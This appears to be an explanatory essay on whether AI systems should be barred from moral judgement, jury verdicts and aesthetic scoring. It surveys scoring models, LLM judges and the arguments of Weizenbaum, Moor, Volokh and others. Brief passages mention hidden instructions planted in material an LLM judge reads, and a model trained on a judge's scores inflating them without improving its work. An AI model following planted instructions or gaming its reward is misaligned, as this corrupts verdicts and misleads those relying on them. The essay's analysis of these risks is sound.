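# Should AI Systems Be Barred from Moral Judgement, Jury Verdicts and Aesthetic Scoring?

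## What automated moral, legal and aesthetic judgement is

Automated judgement is a machine's evaluation of an act, a person or a work on a matter where competent people can disagree. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) presents Delphi, a language model that takes a short description of an act and returns a moral label. Delphi labels killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as OK, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. In October 2025, the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Grok served as the jury in a mock robbery trial and acquitted the defendant, according to UNC School of Law's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial* (2025). The non-profit LAION released a program that scores pictures by predicting how people would answer "How much do you like this image on a scale from 1 to 10?" (Schuhmann, *LAION-Aesthetics*, 2022).

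Automated judgement requires only that a system produce a score, label or verdict that somebody could act on. Some philosophers would not call this judgement. Sparks, in *Machines and Moral Judgment*, reserves the term for the capacity to step back from any motive or formula and ask whether acting on it would be right. On his account, a machine that mechanically maximises happiness does not judge, and neither does one that predicts what people will say about an act.

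### Rules, ratings and prompts

The oldest way to build such a system is to write the standard down. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), a survey of attempts to program ethics into machines, calls this method top-down. In the bottom-up method, the machine learns from examples that people have labelled, and hybrids combine the two. Practical Ethics, an Oxford blog, describes a test of written rules on one of the plainest laws, the speed limit. Researchers recorded a car's speed over an hour-long commute and asked 52 programmers to each write, without conferring, a program that counted violations and issued mock tickets. Even with a law this simple, a programmer has to decide whether one mile an hour over the limit counts and whether ten minutes of speeding is one offence or many.

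Early programs for rating photographs also started from rules. In *Discovering beautiful attributes for aesthetic image analysis*, Marchesotti, Murray and Perronnin (2014) describe how researchers took maxims from photography manuals, such as that a picture should contain opposing colours, and devised a measurement for each, such as a count of the colours present. Marchesotti et al. consider a list drawn from a manual incomplete, with no indication of when, or how far, each rule applies, and they think the measurements capture the rules only roughly. According to the uncodifiability thesis, adding rules would not fix the list, because no finite set of rules captures what a competent judge of morals or art would say in every case.

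A scoring model dispenses with the list. It is a model trained on human ratings to predict the rating a new item would get. For pictures, the procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. People rate a large collection of pictures, and the developer averages the ratings for each one.
2. An existing image model converts every picture into a long row of numbers that encodes its content and style.
3. Training adjusts a set of weights until the weighted sum of those numbers comes close to the average rating.
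4. The same weights then score pictures that nobody has rated.

Delphi is similar to the models that score pictures, but it was trained on sentences, with mostly moral labels rather than numbers. Jiang and colleagues trained it on 1.7 million crowdsourced judgements. With this approach, nobody has to state the standard, as they would when writing rules. Marchesotti and colleagues point out a drawback of models that use general-purpose image features, which is that people can learn that a picture scores high but not why.

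Developers can also use a scoring model's output to train a second model to produce higher-scoring work. A scoring model used this way is called a reward model.

The newest method, known as language model as judge, needs no special training. Someone asks a general language model to grade, rank or decide. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) describes the usual form, in which the model applies the criteria or rubric it is given to another model's output, but the same technique works on an essay or a trial transcript. The standard comes partly from the model's general training and partly from the wording of the request.

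That wording can matter a good deal. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models rate the toxicity and sentiment of sentences, using three levels of instruction and four numerical scales, for 120 possible judges per task. On average, the judges' overall ratings differed from the human ones by only 0.11 points on a seven-point scale, but changing the scale alone could move a judge's average by up to 0.93 points. In a separate task, where the models marked answers as correct or incorrect, switching models changed leniency (the share of a judge's errors that let a wrong answer pass) by up to 56.1 percentage points. A description of an AI judge is therefore incomplete without its model, prompt and scale, and average accuracy can hide which way the judge errs.

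A language model also receives the material it judges through the same channel as its instructions. A document can therefore contain hidden instructions, text that a person does not see but that the model reads and may follow.

### What an average leaves out

Suppose three people rate a picture 2, 9 and 10, and three others rate a second picture 7, 7 and 7. Both pictures have a mean rating of 7, so a scoring model trained on means gets the same target for both, even though the raters disagreed about the first and agreed on the second. The standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the mean) is about 3.6 for the first picture and zero for the second, but data that contains only the means doesn't show this difference.

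Training a model on the individual ratings does not help if it must still return a single number. Training commonly penalises the squared distance between prediction and rating. For the first picture, the penalty for a prediction *s* is (*s* − 2)² + (*s* − 9)² + (*s* − 10)², which is smallest at *s* = 7, a rating that none of the three people gave.

Real collections contain many milder cases of this. The AVA database holds about 255,000 photographs from an online contest site, with an average of about 210 votes each, and *NIMA* (2017) notes that the standard deviation exceeds 1.4 points on the ten-point scale for roughly half of them. One entry for a contest on the theme "Faceless" averaged 5.46 with a variance of 5.27, a standard deviation of about 2.3. When Marchesotti and colleagues looked through such pictures, the ones that divided voters seemed more likely to be edgy or open to interpretation,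 while those with low variance tended to be conventional in style and subject. They judged this by eye and did not run a controlled test, but if they are right, the average discards information about the work on which critics would have most to say.

A developer can keep some of the disagreement among raters. *Brain-Inspired Deep Networks for Image Aesthetics Assessment* (2016) proposes a model that predicts a bell curve for each picture, with a mean and a spread, instead of a single score. This suits most of the pictures, because their ratings cluster around a middle value. It works less well when raters split into two camps. If they vote well above or below 7 but average 7, the bell curve is highest where nobody voted. Not every developer tries to keep the disagreement. In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) found that the LAION predictor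 learned from averaged scores, even though AVA, its largest source, had kept the full distribution of votes.

The arithmetic is the same for moral judgements as for pictures. If five people call an act blameless and five call it monstrous, the average is the same as if all ten had been undecided.

### Questions with and without a ground truth

A ground truth is an answer, established independently of an AI system, that can be used to check the system's output. A camera over the road can provide one for whether a car crossed a white line, but there is none for whether an act was cruel or a picture is beautiful.

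Prewitt (2024), in *Will AI Improve Exponentially At Value Judgments?*, holds that people can be wrong about art and morals but have no way to test whether they are. He observes that they usually substitute a related question that can be tested. For example, nobody can measure whether *Oppenheimer* is a great film, but researchers can survey viewers to find out whether most of them thought it was.

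Every scoring model predicts raters' judgements, so a high accuracy figure shows only that it predicts them well. Research papers often obscure this by calling the ratings themselves "ground truth". In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's experiment, the ground truth for each sentence's toxicity is the average opinion of 15 people. In their marking task, the models were given a verified answer, but for 553 of the 600 items the correct mark was whatever at least 90 per cent of the judges had said, so it was not fully independent of the systems under test. Repeatability does not establish accuracy either. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites a study in which two small models gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with those of a human panel.

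Researchers disagree about whether a model that predicts moral opinion does only that. Jiang and colleagues call Delphi descriptive, meaning it estimates what people would say. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a reply to them, argues that a model which generates moral judgements cannot avoid creating and reinforcing norms. The two claims conflict less than they seem to, because the training data may well describe opinion, but a user who reads the output "it's wrong" is given a ruling rather than a survey result.

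Legal verdicts mix both kinds of question. On a charge of careless driving, camera footage can show that the car crossed the line, but the court must still judge whether a careful driver would have crossed it too, perhaps to avoid a dog. In the mock robbery trial, the AI jurors acquitted on a point of that sort, because they did not find it proved beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant, who was there, shared the robber's intent.

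A machine that finds the facts and then applies a rule by simple logic can reach harsher verdicts than people do. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested this approach with four simple invented codes, covering office clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and online comments, each of which prohibited three features. One group of participants noted which features an item had, without knowing the rule, and the researchers derived the violations from their answers. Another group saw the rule and said whether the item broke it. The two methods should logically give the same results, but the first produced more violations in all four settings, by 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs and by less than 8 for clothing and comments. Models trained on the factual labels were correspondingly harsher than people.

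The researchers suggest that people who know they are judging give the benefit of the doubt in close cases, because a wrong verdict, unlike a wrong description, can harm someone. The participants were online workers applying made-up codes, so the gap may not be the same size in a courtroom. But even with rules chosen for their simplicity, judging did not divide cleanly into a factual part and a mechanical one.

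Legal formalism means deciding by the legal rule alone, without weighing sympathy or fairness in the particular case. Jury nullification is close to the opposite. It occurs when a jury acquits a defendant even though the evidence and the law call for a conviction.

### What a bar could forbid

A bar is a rule that forbids building or using a system for a given kind of judgement. A rule that allows the system under certain conditions, such as audits or a right of appeal, regulates it instead. Proposed bars can vary greatly in how much they forbid.

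The widest ban would forbid building systems that make moral, legal or aesthetic judgements. This would be clear to someone who wants to train a moral classifier or an aesthetic scoring model. It would do little to stop people from using a language model as a judge, because nobody builds a separate system for that; a user just asks a general model a question. To prevent this by banning construction, a legislature would have to ban the general model.

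A narrower bar would forbid machines to decide alone but still let them measure, score or recommend. Much would then depend on what the person who signs the decision actually does. In *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) point out that for some crimes machines can already detect the offence, identify the offender and impose the penalty with no human involved. They want to preserve some of the old inefficiency as a safeguard against perfect enforcement.

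Other proposed bars depend on the subject. Joseph Kennedy, the law professor who designed the mock trial and presided over it, thinks that AI models should not be jurors in criminal cases. His view doesn't cover contract disputes or photography contests. Prewitt would keep AI out of only part of a decision. In his view, a person choosing a career may use AI to explore the options, but should keep its influence out of the part that no evidence can settle. He hopes that custom and a certain distaste, rather than statute, will uphold this.

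Finally, a bar could apply only to systems above some level of capability, which would exempt the speed camera and cover the most advanced general models. It would need an agreed measure of capability, and capability is an imperfect guide to influence. The LAION predictor is a simple linear model on top of an existing image network, yet Schuhmann reports that the roughly 600 million pictures it scored at 5 or higher were used to train the first version of the image generator Stable Diffusion.

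### Why power matters

Capability still matters to the question, partly because a fluent model that gives reasons for its verdict is more persuasive than a crude scoring program. Prewitt expects that as machines get better at predicting what people would say is right or beautiful, more people will defer to them to save effort. Their opinions would then drift towards the machine's, and its measured accuracy would rise even if the machine had not improved. He contrasts this with chess, where players who learn from an engine can confirm by winning that they learned something true.

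A biased juror affects only the trials he sits on, and another juror's opposite bias may offset his elsewhere, but a model used everywhere makes the same mistake everywhere. Taylor and colleagues note that researchers have used the LAION predictor both to choose training pictures for image generators and to grade the pictures those generators produce, so a quirk in its scoring can influence what a generator learns and then raise the grades of the pictures that reflect it.

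Training a system on a judge's scores makes the judge's small mistakes larger. A judge that slightly overrates long essays does little harm if it marks one batch, but if it serves as the reward model for a system that writes essays, training will push that system to write longer essays for as long as they score higher. A capable model can also be both the writer and the judge whose scores the writer trains on, and then its scores may rise without any outside check on whether the work has improved.

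People take three positions on such systems. Some argue that machines should be barred from moral, legal and aesthetic judgement, because nobody can write the standards down or because the systems fail and people can game them. Others argue that machines should be allowed to judge because they can be more consistent than people. Those in between would let machines advise as long as a person decides.

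## The case for barring machines from judging

Some arguments for a bar assume that machines judge badly, and would no longer hold if machines judged well. Others would apply even if a machine's verdicts were as good as a person's. The best known of these is in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), by Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT.

### Weizenbaum and his critics

In the 1960s Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements back into questions, and it troubled him that people confided in it. In his book he grants that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, some of which may be correct, but he regards the issue as ethical rather than technological. In a passage that *Judging Computation* quotes, he says that computers "ought not be given such tasks" because they would reach even the correct decisions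 on bases that no human being should accept.

In *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), Weizenbaum repeats that he can see no limit to the intelligence a computer might in principle reach. But he expects that intelligence, however great it becomes, to remain alien in some areas of human life, because a computer's experience of the world must differ from a person's. The Social Science Research Council's summary of his *Computer Power and Human Reason* describes a related distinction between deciding, which is calculation that a programmer can automate, and choosing, which depends on judgement and so takes in emotions and other non-mathematical factors.

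He also opposed computer psychotherapy because he feared that patients would come to see themselves as objects. Surgeons, he observed, need some detachment to cut into a living body, but many end up seeing everyone, including themselves, as something to cut and sew. A patient treated by a computer could recover and still be harmed in this way. By the same reasoning, a defendant could object to a machine's sentence even if a judge would have passed the same one.

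John McCarthy, a Stanford researcher who helped found the field of AI, reviewed Weizenbaum's book harshly. In a draft of the review, McCarthy (1976) complains that Weizenbaum makes extreme statements and later contradicts them, making it hard to tell what he believes. In *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* (1976), McCarthy rejects the idea that a computer's different experience would stop it from understanding people. He points out that people who are both deaf and blind can develop views of the world surprisingly similar to everyone else's. This example is limited evidence about computers, because deaf-blind people still have human bodies and grow up in human families.

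McCarthy is more convincing about the word "cure". Weizenbaum had observed that lobotomies also "cure" certain mental disorders, and asked what patients lost in the process. McCarthy answers that an operation which destroys essential parts of someone's personality is not a cure. If he is right, damage to a patient's self-image is a side effect, and doctors can test for it as they test for others. McCarthy thought it was too early to build a psychiatric program, but he asks what would be immoral about trying to write one with medicine's usual precautions. A clinical trial could show whether patients felt like objects after talking to a machine, but not whether machine therapy would change how a whole culture thinks about people, which was Weizenbaum's larger worry.

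Weizenbaum called it obscene even to ask what a judge knows that we could not tell a computer. McCarthy asked how a graduate student could be sure of not committing such an obscenity. A legal bar would run into the same problem. A legislature can forbid machines to pass sentence, but if it banned every task to which computers are "alien", officials would have to decide which tasks those were.

In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979), the philosopher James Moor argues that Weizenbaum confuses a lack of information with a lack of competence. A doctor from outside a community may treat its infections better than anyone who lives there. Moor also asks what Weizenbaum means by the "bases" of a decision. If he means the machine's internal workings, these need not resemble a person's. A checkers program that evaluated positions with a polynomial had already beaten a champion.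 If he means the reasons the machine gives, a machine might conceivably offer outstanding ones, such as detailed precedents or a theory of justice. Moor claims only that Weizenbaum has not shown this to be impossible.

Moor then considers three rules that might seem to justify a bar, and finds a counterexample to each:

- **Computers should never make decisions that people want to make.** If a computer's diagnoses would save many lives, that matters more than people's wish to make the diagnoses themselves.
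- **Computers should never make decisions that people make better.** Some work is so dangerous or tedious that it may be worth accepting slightly worse decisions to spare people from it.
- **Computers should never make decisions that people cannot override.** If computers drove more safely than people, and accidents soared whenever people took over, it would be better to stop them from taking over.

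Moor concludes that we should use computers wherever they serve our goals better than people do, but should never let them decide what our basic goals and values are or how to rank them. A later paper, *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, argues that this limit cannot be maintained because values are intertwined with computer decision making. For example, a sentencing program that reduces a burglar's sentence because he was poor implicitly ranks mercy above deterrence. If that objection is right, Moor's narrow prohibition either covers a great deal of automated judgement or can't be enforced.

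Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, points out that Weizenbaum's position, pushed to extremes, implies that the worst human decision makers are better than the best program. Anyone who defends a permanent bar has to accept this or explain why a cruel or drunken judge is also disqualified.

### Predicting a ruling and making one

In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith calls what present AI systems do "reckoning", meaning calculation, which is often powerful. He argues that judgement also requires something they lack, a commitment to getting the world right and acting responsibly in it. Chakravarti, a scholar of juries, summarises his view in *AI Is Showing Up in Court Cases* (2026) as saying that people who judge must work out how ethical ideals apply in particular conditions and grapple with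 what others think is at stake.

Suppose an auditing program flags an expense claim because it resembles past frauds. An auditor who cares about not accusing an honest employee may stop to ask whether the resemblance means anything in this case. The program can run a second check if somebody has told it to, but on Smith's account nothing is at stake for it either way. Moor would reply that we should compare how often each accuses honest people. Smith's distinction matters most in unusual cases, where past performance is a poor guide and the auditor's concern may lead her to notice something odd.

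Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, argues that even a machine with a perfect record should not be a judge. He imagines a "syntax monster" that knows the statistical patterns in all existing texts and can predict, word for word, what any human judge would write. A court replaces its judge with the monster, which rules that Tom must pay Chris ten shillings. When Tom asks why, the monster's true answer is that certain patterns of characters tend to follow others. This may explain the ruling, but it gives Tom no reason to pay.

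Ebrahimi Afrouzi argues that a ruling must rest on something that could in principle justify it, such as a rule, a precedent or a legal value. The justification doesn't have to succeed. A judge who mechanically applies a bad rule still meets the requirement, because a rule concerns what people ought to do. In his view, AI that works from correlations never meets it, even if its rulings match a good judge's exactly.

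One reply is that the monster's ruling would contain reasons, since it copies the judge's text. The law professor Eugene Volokh, whom Ebrahimi Afrouzi quotes, thinks that a persuasive written argument should be enough, even if it does not describe how the machine reached its result. Ebrahimi Afrouzi answers that somebody can usually invent a justification after a decision, and that a court's legitimacy depends partly on having actually decided for reasons. A human judge could supply the missing reasons by reviewing each case from scratch, but then the machine would be redundant. In practice, he adds, an overworked judge might just approve what the machine wrote.

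This argument is weakest in its step from "the system works from correlations" to "the system does not decide for reasons". Critics can also describe a human judge's decision as neurons firing, which isn't a reason for a ruling either. Ebrahimi Afrouzi says that this describes the judge at the wrong level, because her reasoning emerges from her brain activity and doesn't reduce to it. A defender of machines can say that a large model's reasoning likewise emerges from its statistics and doesn't reduce to them. Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that algorithms do reduce to the activity of their circuits, but whether a model's reasoning differs from a judge's in this way is what the two sides dispute.

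Part of the disagreement can be tested. Many language models now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Researchers can alter a step in it, for instance by removing a precedent, and see whether the verdict changes. If it does, the precedent helped produce the verdict. If the model returns the same verdict whatever the written reasons are, Ebrahimi Afrouzi's suspicion is justified for that model. The test would at least show whether a model's written reasons affect its verdicts, but it would not satisfy him completely, because he could still say that the model only predicts which verdict usually follows such reasons.

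His standard also seems to favour simple machines over sophisticated ones. He lists automated payment orders among the practices he condemns. Yet software that orders payment under a rule that unpaid debts are due would seem to decide by a rule, which is all he requires of a human judge. If so, his bar would allow a crude rule-based program but exclude a language model that makes better decisions.

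He acknowledges that the argument has limits. It does not apply to breathalysers or traffic lights, because the demand comes from the law and the device only supplies a fact or a signal. It also does not apply to art criticism. He thinks nothing important would be missing if a newspaper printed the monster's prediction of its literary critic's review instead of the review, because the rationale behind a review does not matter in the way that a court's does. Many readers would disagree, since they want to know what a critic saw in a book. But a novelist with a bad review has no claim to a reason comparable to Tom's, because Tom is being made to pay.

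Juries are harder for his argument to cover because they give no reasons, and two jurors may vote the same way on different grounds. He suggests that jurors only settle facts, which requires no normative reasons, or that each juror has a reason but keeps it private. He is not sure that either reply works, and accepts that he may have to restrict his argument to trials without a jury. If jurors only settle facts, his argument gives no ground for keeping machines off juries.

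### What human jurors contribute

Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), base their case on equality among citizens. They expect arguments about machine errors to weaken as the technology improves. They argue instead that, in a democracy, the people who judge should themselves be liable to judgement. A juror who convicts a neighbour of assault could one day be tried under the same law. A machine cannot go to prison, so it has nothing comparable at risk. They accept that machines could serve as jurors and judges once machines can also be defendants.

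In practice, human judges and jurors are not always interchangeable with the people they judge. A wealthy judge is unlikely to face a charge of stealing food. In *What Happens When 'Your Honor' Is a Robot?*, Mystal (2026) complains that predominantly white juries try Black Americans under laws that white people wrote. This weakens the claim that existing courts achieve role reversal, but it does not show that the ideal is wrong. Its supporters can call for fairer jury selection, whereas no method of selection would put a machine at risk of conviction.

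In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the law professor Aziz Huq examines four possible grounds for a general right to a human decision: accuracy across the population, a person's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the quality of the reasoning and its attention to the individual, and harmful effects on others. He finds that none of them justifies such a right, and would usually prefer a right to a "well-calibrated" machine decision. A risk score is calibrated if the predicted rates match what happens, so that of 100 people with a 30% predicted risk of missing a court date, about 30 miss it.

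Huq's alternative works best where someone can check the prediction, as a court can check whether a person it released came back for the hearing. Cruelty and fairness have no ground truth, so nobody can calibrate a score for them. His conclusion also leaves room for a narrower right. Someone could agree that people have no right to a human decision about a parking permit and still hold that the state should not convict anyone of a crime without human jurors.

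Chakravarti defends this narrower position. She discusses *Mercy*, a 2026 film in which an AI judge gives a police officer accused of murder a guilt score of 97.5% and will have him executed unless he lowers it to 92%. In her view, a score measures how much uncertainty there is, while jurors must also consider what kind it is. Suppose two jurors each feel 90% sure that a defendant is guilty. One has doubts because a witness seemed evasive, and might want to talk it over. The other has doubts because the police never tested the knife for fingerprints, and might conclude that the prosecution has failed to prove its case.

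A machine could list its doubts in addition to returning a number, so this difference may not last. Chakravarti's other claim depends less on what machines can do. She thinks that jurors should feel the weight of possibly punishing an innocent person, and that their willingness to answer for the decision is part of what makes the punishment legitimate. She cites the legal historian James Whitman, who traces the standard of reasonable doubt to medieval Christians' fear of taking on a judgement that belonged to God.

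Whitman's history also complicates Chakravarti's claim. He suggests that requiring unanimity gives jurors "moral comfort" by letting twelve people share the responsibility. If so, the rule relieves part of the burden that she wants jurors to bear. She also offers no evidence that anguished jurors reach more accurate verdicts, since her argument concerns legitimacy. An innocent defendant might reasonably prefer a machine that felt nothing and was wrong less often. Whether he would be entitled to it depends on whether a verdict is only a finding about him or also an act his fellow citizens must answer for.

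Jury nullification gives a more concrete reason to keep human jurors. A government that passes an unjust law still needs a jury's cooperation to convict people under it. In 1670, a London jury refused to convict the Quakers William Penn and William Mead, who had preached in the street. The court fined the jurors and jailed those who would not pay, until a higher court ruled that judges could not punish jurors for their verdict. In the 1850s, some juries in the northern United States would not convict people who had helped slaves escape.

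Nullification has also protected murderers. In 1955, an all-white jury in Mississippi acquitted two white men of murdering Emmett Till, a Black teenager, and the men later admitted the killing to a magazine. Nullification lets jurors follow their consciences, good or bad, so whether it does more good than harm depends on the laws and the jurors of the time.

A developer could train a machine to acquit when a law seems unjust, but this would not reproduce the check that juries provide. Jurors can resist the state because it doesn't control how they vote. Somebody has to choose a machine's settings in advance, and if the state buys the system, it can specify one that always follows the law. Using a private supplier would not solve the problem because, as Mystal points out, the companies behind AI justice can secretly adjust their proprietary software when they dislike its results. A government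 that wanted to control human juries would have to influence twelve new people in every trial.

### The practical argument

The practical case for a bar makes no claim about what judgement is. It has three premises:

1. Moral and aesthetic judgements, and much of a legal verdict, have no ground truth, so errors go unseen.
2. People adapt to the score, so it becomes a worse guide to what it was supposed to measure.
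3. One system replaces many independent judges, so its errors repeat.

Errors in judging go unseen, whether the judge is a machine or a human. Moor proposes examining the judge's reasons. He distinguishes decisions under clear standards, such as picking a winning horse, from decisions under fuzzy ones, such as grading an essay. If a gambler keeps winning, his reasons hardly matter. A professor has no such record of correct grades, so we judge her competence by how well she can justify the grades she gives.

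Moor's example of a machine that passes this kind of test is MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on treating bacterial infections. It had more than 200 rules and could explain how it reached its conclusions. In a preliminary evaluation, experts accepted 75% of its treatment recommendations. But MYCIN's explanations came from the rules it had used. A language model can write a good justification whether or not the reasons in it influenced the answer, so a good justification is weaker evidence of competence for a language model than it was for MYCIN.

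Human judges can also use disagreement as a partial substitute for ground truth. If three judges read the same file and one would acquit, the others have a reason to look again. A court that uses one model for every case loses this signal, unless it varies the prompt or consults a different model.

Moor also warns against trusting a machine's authority. A company might announce that a computer has decided to lay off 20% of the staff, even though managers chose the figure and the computer only found the employees with the least seniority. He insists that people remain responsible for asking what a computer is competent to do and what evidence supports that, partly because nobody can sue the computer.

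**People adapt to the score.** Prewitt worries that opinion will drift towards the machine's, but people can also adapt more deliberately, by searching for errors that help them. Suppose a model's essay marks are typically off by 5 points out of 100, and the error changes with the wording. A student writes 100 versions of equal quality and submits the one that scores highest. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the student can expect to gain about 12.5 points without improving the essay.

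People adapt to human judges too. Lawyers choose arguments that a particular judge likes, and students learn what an examiner rewards. But a lawyer can't privately present 100 versions of a case to a judge before trial. A court could reduce the problem by keeping its model secret or limiting how often people can use it, although a defendant needs access to the system to challenge its verdict. Deliberate manipulation, including hidden instructions, is another danger.

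**Copies of a model repeat each other's errors.** Suppose three jurors each reach the right verdict 80% of the time, and one juror's mistake makes another's no more likely. All three are right 51.2% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) and exactly two are right 38.4% of the time (3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2), so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. Three identical copies of a model would always make the same mistakes, so if each were right 80% of the time, their majority would also be right only 80% of the time. Increasing the jury to 11 raises the figure for independent jurors to 98.8% but leaves the figure for copies at 80%.

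The difference is greatest when a conviction must be unanimous. Suppose each juror has a 20% chance of voting to convict an innocent defendant. Three independent jurors would all make this mistake in 0.8% of cases (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), while three copies of one juror would make it in 20%. Independence also makes it harder to convict the guilty. If each juror has an 80% chance of voting to convict a guilty defendant, three independent jurors all do so only 51.2% of the time, while the copies do so 80% of the time. A legal system that considers it much worse to convict an innocent person than to free a guilty one should accept that trade-off.

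These figures overstate the accuracy of human juries, because real jurors are not independent. They hear the same evidence, talk to each other and may share prejudices. If three jurors behaved like copies in half of all cases and independently in the other half, their majority would be right 84.8% of the time. A machine that was right 90% of the time would beat both this jury and the independent one. And if each juror were right only 40% of the time, perhaps because of a common prejudice, an independent majority would be right only 35.2% of the time, less often than any one of them. The calculation therefore supports human juries only if jurors are individually competent, reasonably independent and not much less accurate than the machine.

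Two systems with the same error rate can also distribute their errors very differently. Suppose that 1,000 people come to trial, 200 of whom testify through an interpreter. If separate judges make random mistakes in 20% of cases, they get about 40 of the 200 wrong, and about 160 of the other 800. A single model that fails only on interpreted testimony could get all 200 wrong and everyone else right. Both make about 200 errors, but the model gives everyone who needs an interpreter the wrong verdict, and people may even mistake its consistency for fairness.

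One advantage of repeated errors is that fixing the model would correct all 200 verdicts in future, while retraining hundreds of judges would be slow and uncertain. But somebody would have to notice the pattern first. Officials could compare conviction rates in cases with and without interpreted testimony and investigate any difference, but it would be much harder to notice that a model undervalues a certain kind of remorse or style of painting.

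### How long each bar would last

The practical argument supports a bar only until AI systems improve, or until courts and other users change how they use them. Better accuracy, the use of several genuinely different models, and limits on repeated attempts would each weaken it. The arguments that would still apply if the systems gave better answers mostly concern courts and the state's power to punish, and none of them clearly justifies a ban on scoring photographs.

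| Argument | Would better systems end the bar? | What the bar would cover |
|---|---|---|
| Weizenbaum: machines remain alien and treat people as objects | No | Psychiatry, judging and other tasks that need human understanding |
| Smith: machines reckon but do not judge | Only if a new kind of system were committed to getting the world right | Any task that needs judgement |
| Ebrahimi Afrouzi: correlations are not reasons | No, as long as AI works from correlations | Court rulings and other decisions that require reasons |
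| Brennan-Marquez and Henderson: judges should be liable to judgement | No, unless machines can be defendants | Criminal trials above all |
| Chakravarti: jurors must answer for punishment | No | Jury verdicts |
| Nullification: jurors can refuse to enforce a law | No, as long as somebody else controls the machine's settings | Criminal juries |
| Practical argument: errors are hidden, exploited and repeated | Yes | Moral, legal and aesthetic judgement |

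Smith's place in the table is the least certain, because he thinks present methods do not lead to machines that can judge but does not claim that no machine ever could. Ebrahimi Afrouzi likewise leaves imagined machines with minds of their own out of his argument, but he expects no improvement in data or computing power to change how existing kinds of AI reach their answers.

A temporary bar also needs an agreed test for when to lift it, or it could last indefinitely. For bail, officials could compare a model's predictions with what released defendants did. Moral and aesthetic judgements lack a ground truth, which helps to justify the bar but also makes it hard to show that a system has improved enough. Legislators would have to choose a substitute, such as agreement with a panel of respected judges, and a system could meet that standard by copying the panel's mistakes.

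## The case for letting machines judge

The best-known defence of machine judges is *Chief Justice Robots* (Volokh, 2019), which argues that if a program's written opinions persuade a panel of expert evaluators as often as human judges' opinions do, we should in principle accept it as a judge. Other defenders start from the faults of existing courts, where judges can disagree widely about the same case and many people cannot afford a hearing. A few writers would give AI far larger decisions than any court makes.

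### Volokh's persuasion test

Volokh wrote when AI legal analysis was "in its infancy", and he offers thought experiments rather than a forecast. He starts from the principle that we should consider a judge's output, not the method behind it. He thinks we should use a computer that reliably diagnoses illnesses whether or not we call it intelligent, and that the same applies to one that writes sound rulings. The output must include reasons, because he doubts people would find bare results credible. Susienka rejects this starting point in *Bearing the Moral Weight* because she thinks handing high-stakes decisions to machines can degrade human dignity even when the machine is right.

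Volokh argues that a machine has to match the average of the people it would replace, not the best judges. For a seat on the Supreme Court, that standard means respected appellate judges. He would check this with the Modified John Henry Test, named after the railway worker in American folklore who raced a steam drill. To test software that writes legal briefs, ten lawyers would write ten briefs each and the software would write briefs on the same issues. Ten retired judges would then say which briefs persuaded them most, without knowing who wrote what. The test for an AI judge would use judicial opinions instead.

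He chooses persuasion as the test because observers disagree about which rulings are fair, wise or correct, and a single observer may find several defensible. Anyone who reads an opinion can still say whether it convinced her that the result was legally right. He applies this test only to questions of law and the application of law to facts, and would test fact-finding differently.

He also bases the judge's design on persuasion. The program writes the most persuasive opinion it can for every plausible result, estimates how persuasive the evaluators would find each one, and issues the one with the highest estimate.

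A court would reach this point by promoting the software gradually, as a law firm promotes an associate. The software would first interpret for witnesses who do not speak English, later draft opinions to a judge's instructions, and then propose results of its own. If judges consistently adopted its proposals, the court could let it decide. Volokh accepts that this would probably require changes to the federal and state constitutions, and his conclusion depends on protecting the software against hacking.

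The design is weak when a program can argue both sides well. Suppose 90% of evaluators accept its opinion for a tenant, but 88% would have accepted its opinion for the landlord if they had read that one instead. The program's 90% score then mostly measures how well it writes. The organisers could show evaluators both opinions and ask which result they prefer. Volokh could reply that human judges also write convincing opinions in cases that could have gone either way, and that in some of these the law permits either result. But then passing the test shows only that experts find a machine's rulings acceptable, not that the rulings are correct.

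Ten cases are also too few to reveal rare but appalling mistakes. A program that makes one in 1% of cases has a 90% chance of getting through ten cases without any (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904). The organisers would need about 300 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

### Noise

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, makes a different complaint about human judges in *Noise* (2021). By noise they mean unwanted variation between judgements that ought to be the same, as when a sentence depends on which judge happens to be free. Bias, by contrast, is an average error in one direction, as in a court where every judge is too harsh.

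Partridge and Eldridge's *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (1974) asked 50 federal judges to sentence the same defendants from identical reports. In an extortion case, the sentences ranged from three years in prison with no fine to 20 years and a $65,000 fine. In 16 of 20 cases, the judges did not all agree on whether the defendant should go to prison. The study shows how far experienced judges can differ on the same case. It doesn't measure how far American judges differ now, because the sentences were hypothetical and Congress later tried to narrow such differences with sentencing guidelines, which the Supreme Court made advisory in 2005.

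The mean squared error combines the two kinds of error. It equals the bias squared plus the noise squared. Suppose the right sentence is 5 years and three judges give 3, 6 and 9. Their average is 6, so the bias is 1 year. The noise squared is the average squared distance from 6, which is (9 + 0 + 9) / 3 = 6. The mean squared error is therefore 1 + 6 = 7. A machine that always gives 6 years has the same bias as the judges but no noise, so its mean squared error is 1.

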